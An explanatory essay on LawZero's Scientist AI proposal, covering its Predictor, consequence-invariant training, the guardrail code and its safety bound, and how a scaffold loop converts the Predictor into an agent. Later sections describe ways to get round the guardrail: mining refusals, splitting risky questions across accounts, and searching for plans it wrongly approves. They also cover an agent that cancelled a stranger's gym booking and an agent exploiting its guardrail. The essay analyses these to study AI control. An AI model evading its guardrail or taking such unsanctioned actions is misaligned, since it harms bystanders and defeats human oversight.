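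A second network, the Explainer, proposes explanations for each record during training. One must always be that the recorded claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training favors the ones that account for the data well. This gives the Predictor practice with questions of fact even in subjects like history, where nearly all the data are things people said. The Explainer can also propose relevant considerations when a user asks a question, so the system can average over several lines of reasoning.

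Contextualization also addresses the danger that a predictor asked for an outstanding paper will imitate a dangerous AI author. A user of Scientist AI would ask whether a claim is true, not what an author would write. But the Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would say X", since the two match on most of the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because one fact can explain thousands of records more simply than a separate account of each speaker can. Their argument is convincing for the shape of the Earth, which many measurements confirm, but weaker where most people share a mistake and nobody has measured anything. They present their claim as an assumption to test and acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report everything it has learned.

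### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The Predictor's training has a single target, the answer that an ideal statistician would give:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, and it favors simpler explanations. In the 2025 paper, each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits to include a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely. Every properly posed question has one correct answer, so an ideal Predictor could not choose an answer for the effects that answer would have.

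Consequence-invariant training uses no signal that depends on the effects of the model's deployed answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of released forecasts. It also rules out keeping whichever version of the model has the best record after release, which is one way a forecaster that steers its users could be selected over an honest one. LawZero may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The rule would be hard for a business to follow, because companies normally drop a product if customers dislike its results.

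The Predictor must still be able to predict the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to handle questions such as "What would happen if the system released the answer 55 percent?", treating the release as an action from outside. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, the scaffold picks one by a written rule that people can inspect.

They also express consequence-invariance as a symmetry. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's announced forecast slightly changes the odds. One possible Predictor pushes the counter towards +5, and its mirror image pushes it towards −5. Consequence-invariant training treats the two alike, so it cannot favor one over the other based on where the counter ends up. But a Predictor that pushes the counter towards 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule it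 out. The condition is also difficult to test by observing a model's answers.

### The toxin query

The guardrail is the part of the scaffold that can withhold an answer. LawZero illustrates it with a dangerous question:

1. A user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.
2. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55 percent.
3. Before releasing that number, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the release is to cause one of the harms on a list that the designers wrote. The answer is 30 percent.
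4. The scaffold asks for the chance of the same harms if it releases nothing.
5. The extra risk is above the designers' threshold, so the user receives only the output "noprediction".

In code:

```
def answer(query):
    q = predictor(query)
    risk = predictor(HARM, do=release(q))
    baseline = predictor(HARM, do=release("noprediction"))
    if log_odds(risk) - log_odds(baseline) >= THRESHOLD:
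        return "noprediction"
    return q
```

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). LawZero's example doesn't give a baseline probability of harm, but suppose it is 10 percent. Releasing the answer then raises the odds of harm from 1/9 to 3/7, an increase of 1.35 in log-odds. If the threshold is an increase of 0.5, the scaffold withholds the answer.

The guardrail is a small planner. It has a world model (the Predictor), two candidate actions (release or abstain), a goal score (the risk of harm) and a rule for choosing between the actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it to respond to consequences, and they consider this safe because the goal is written in code that people can read. The design therefore depends on using the same world model for evaluation and planning.

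The rule also assumes that silence is harmless. If a parent asks whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose of pills, a reply of "noprediction" could lead to the child's death. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Training never produces a perfect Predictor, and an imperfect one might underestimate harm often enough to let a disaster through the guardrail. The 2026 paper, released in June, limits the probability of this:

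P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering. The harm might be the system escaping human oversight.

The proof sorts possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, a number that measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody can calculate the real ones in practice.

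Before training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, and the same limit applies to the average over all bands. This proof takes only a few lines, but showing that the two terms are small is difficult.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users while a Predictor checks its replies. The Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies in all. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

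They do not claim that the errors are independent. A Predictor that generally underestimates gradual harm would approve all 10,000 replies because of that one flaw. If one in 1,000 Predictors in some band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues require training to include many questions about harm, so the flaw would increase the loss. The higher loss would put the Predictor in a different band, but it does not show that such Predictors are rare there. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate can fail if many networks with the same loss make the same kind of harmful error.

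The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Since training receives no signal about what deployed answers cause, it could only make dangerous Predictors more common by accident. This is plausible, but training also has to turn a random network into an extremely good predictor, and networks can learn to search along the way. Nobody knows whether such abilities tend to come with dangerous patterns of error. This would be hard to check, because random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one are far too rare to sample.

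| Step in the argument | Support in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from C_bad and R_shell | Proof |
| The ideal answers are consequence-invariant | Proof |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band | Geometric argument, with a proof for a simplified case |
| Training does not make them much more common | A required condition, with an informal argument |
| "X is true" comes to mean what people mean by it | Informal argument and proposed tests |
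| With ideal answers, the guardrail limits the total harm from a whole series of answers | An assumption to check for each use |

The third and fourth rows matter most. Readers who doubt the fourth can use a simpler result in the paper: a Predictor with enough computing power comes close to the ideal answers, so its guardrail becomes nearly as good as the ideal one. That result does not establish how much computing power is enough, and it still depends on the last two rows.

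Even the ideal answers depend on the data, so an honest Predictor will miss a hazard if the records contain too little about it. The designers also have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem, but they think the guardrail can work with a less perfect one.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It proposes training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Other proposed tests would check whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether it gives the same answer when a claim is paraphrased or translated. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026),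 an overview from LawZero, states that the organisation is building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

In the short term, LawZero plans to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail. The safety argument does not cover this version, because it would start from a network that has already learned to imitate people.

### The delivery robot on Scientist AI

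Bengio and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system." They leave misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds out of their analysis. Suppose someone connects the Predictor to the delivery robot and writes the goal as a statement: "The parcel reaches the desk by the fourth step, and the robot stays off the wet floor and out of the kitchen."

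```
def next_action(situation, steps_left):
    best = max(all_plans(steps_left), key=lambda plan:
               predictor(GOAL, given=situation, do=plan))
    return best[0]

for steps_left in (4, 3, 2, 1):
    carry_out(next_action(observe(), steps_left))
```

At the first step, the loop queries the Predictor once for each of the 81 plans. A good Predictor gives a high probability for east, east, north, north and nearly zero for the other 80. The robot moves one square east, and the loop adds the new observation to the next set of queries and repeats until the parcel arrives. Each answer is the probability that a plan achieves the goal, so it supplies both the world model and the goal score. The rest of the planner is the list of plans and a call to `max`, which picks the plan with the highest probability.

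This loop doesn't change the Predictor. The whole system is an agent even if the Predictor's training is perfectly consequence-invariant, every answer is honest and the safety bound holds. The guardrail doesn't stop the system, and shouldn't, because delivering a parcel is harmless.

Bengio and colleagues described a similar conversion in 2025. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have a scaffold carry out each answer. Feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next question would give it a kind of memory, even though the Predictor keeps nothing from one question to the next.

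The qualities that make Scientist AI a trustworthy adviser would also make it easier to plan with than many other predictors. A weather model has no input for an action, and V-JEPA 2 needed a new predictor before it could control a robot. Scientist AI accepts any action that a user can describe in words. LawZero also wants it to predict what an action causes, not just what usually follows it, and a planner needs predictions of this kind. Its honest estimates of uncertainty would help a search avoid plans that look good only because of prediction errors.

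### What could stop the loop

LawZero says in its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is about the Predictor. Keeping people from building a planner with it requires further measures, each of which makes the system less useful.

Fornasiere and colleagues say access will need to be restricted and regulated. The most important restriction is keeping the Predictor's parameters secret. The guardrail is in the scaffold, and the Predictor never abstains by itself, so anyone who copies the parameters gets a version without a guardrail. Secrecy also prevents outside scientists from inspecting the model or adapting it to their work.

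LawZero could also limit the number of questions. The robot needs 81 for its first move, but it would need only three if a language model suggested three sensible plans. A chemist comparing 20 drugs on five side effects needs 100 questions. A limit low enough to stop a skilled planner would therefore also stop many researchers.

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that two rules will be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. The second rule also blocks loops like AutoGPT, which rely on predictions of what a capable assistant would do next. But both rules allow the robot's loop, which needs only predictions of whether a parcel will arrive after certain moves. They also allow the toxin query, which is about facts, so only the guardrail blocks it.

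LawZero could stop both by refusing all questions about the effects of actions. But this would rule out many of the uses it proposes, such as predicting whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. Even the rule against questions about agents excludes much of economics, politics and psychology.

A low threshold stops more harmful plans, but it also makes the guardrail refuse to answer toxicologists and safety inspectors. Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail especially strict about rare harms. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, over three times as much as the toxin answer. Designers can reduce this strictness by treating all risks below some small probability as equal.

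A refusal can also reveal information. If the system answers when a recipe is unlikely to work and refuses when it would probably work, a user can submit many recipes and keep the ones the system refuses. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to refuse every question on the subject, including those with harmless answers.

Heitzig proposes that the guardrail use a range of probabilities of harm and base its decision on the upper end. It could then release an answer, abstain or defer the decision. This would make the guardrail more cautious when the evidence is unclear, but the system would give fewer direct answers on new subjects, where advice may be most valuable.

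**Checks on whole plans.** Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, so the guardrail releases every answer. If the increases add up, 50 answers raise the chance of harm from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. A user who wants the toxin could ask about each ingredient and step separately.

Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers. The scaffold would then have to store each person's questions, which reduces privacy, and a user could still spread the questions over several accounts. Once the budget was used up, the system would have to refuse even slightly risky questions. It would also need a way to combine the risks of different answers, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers of each system.

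Checking a complete plan can reveal harm that no single step shows, but only if the designers thought to check for that kind of harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a user in Australia who asked an agent to move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue and then could not undo the change. A guardrail that checked only for injuries, crimes and large financial losses might have approved the plan.

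Lu and Bengio propose having a scaffold make plans and the Predictor check each important action before it happens. If the scaffold plans to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software then allows the action, adds restrictions, requests a new plan, sends the decision to a person or switches to a safe fallback.

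As with Karnofsky's tool AI, the main drawback of requiring human approval is delay, and approval helps only when the person can judge the plan. People asked about every action would become careless, but if they are asked only about actions the Predictor rates as risky, they will never see the risky ones it wrongly rates as safe.

Asking for a new plan creates another problem, because it makes the guardrail part of a search. If the guardrail mistakenly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, a planner that submitted 10,000 different harmful plans would get about ten approved. Long searches with DINO-WM failed in the same way.

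All of these measures control the people and software around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical solutions alone cannot prevent Scientist AI from being misused or converted into an agent, and also called for laws, regulation and international treaties.

### Agency in readable code

LawZero accepts agency in some systems built on the Predictor. Some object that useful AI has to act, and LawZero replies that the action can happen in the scaffold, where people can read the goal and the rules. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with goals hidden in a network's parameters.

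This is an advantage because anyone can see that the goal of the robot's loop is to deliver a parcel, and a programmer can change that goal by editing one sentence. The search inside the Sokoban network was much harder to find. An auditor can also confirm that the scaffold calls the guardrail before every action, and can check its records later.

But an auditor can't tell which plan the loop will select by reading its code. The line with `max` looks the same whether the best plan is to drive around a puddle or to cancel somebody's reservation, so the auditor has to run the search and examine the results. Audits also don't protect people from scaffolds that nobody audits.

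Hidden goals could also return through whatever proposes the candidate plans. For a task more complicated than delivering a parcel, no programmer can list all the plans, so the scaffold would probably ask another AI to suggest them. Bengio and colleagues allow a scaffold to use an untrusted agent together with a guardrail. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part of Scientist AI that generates ideas can sometimes be misleading or self-serving, as long as a neutral Predictor judges its proposals. This works if the Predictor is at least as good at spotting tricks as the idea generator is at inventing them.

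LawZero plans to build agents this way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that critics had seen it as a flaw that people could so easily turn the Predictor into an agent by searching for actions likely to succeed. Bengio confirmed that LawZero intends to do basically that while keeping the Predictor's safety properties.

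Asking about both goals together does not guarantee safety. Suppose a fast route gives the robot a 99 percent chance of arriving on time and a 90 percent chance of not bumping into anyone. On a slower route, the chances are 80 and 100 percent. If the two goals are independent, the robot achieves both 89 percent of the time on the fast route and 80 percent on the slow one. A system that maximized the chance of achieving both would take the fast route and bump into someone on one trip in ten, so it would need a separate limit on harm.

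Bengio worries most about an agent that learns to exploit its guardrail. If developers trained the agent and guardrail separately and the agent became much more capable, it could find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Part of his solution is to have the Predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject actions it cannot judge well. This may help but is unlikely to be enough. Penalizing plans with uncertain predictions helped DINO-WM, but many of its plans still failed. LawZero's agent would need to do much better before anyone could trust it with dangerous actions.

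### The critics' case

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) grant that a highly capable AI does not have to be an agent. The first of their two objections to relying on this is that human supervision is slow and expensive, so the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. Consequence-invariant training does not reduce the incentive to build such agents.

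Their second objection is that an oracle in a persistent world is already an agent, and its answers are its actions. If its goal is to minimize its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to get users to ask easier questions. The objection holds for an oracle with that goal, but LawZero designed consequence-invariant training to avoid giving the Predictor a goal.

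The first objection is therefore the more serious one for LawZero, and Bengio partly accepts it. He told 80,000 Hours that he had put too much emphasis on predictors without goals, when the world is demanding and building agents.
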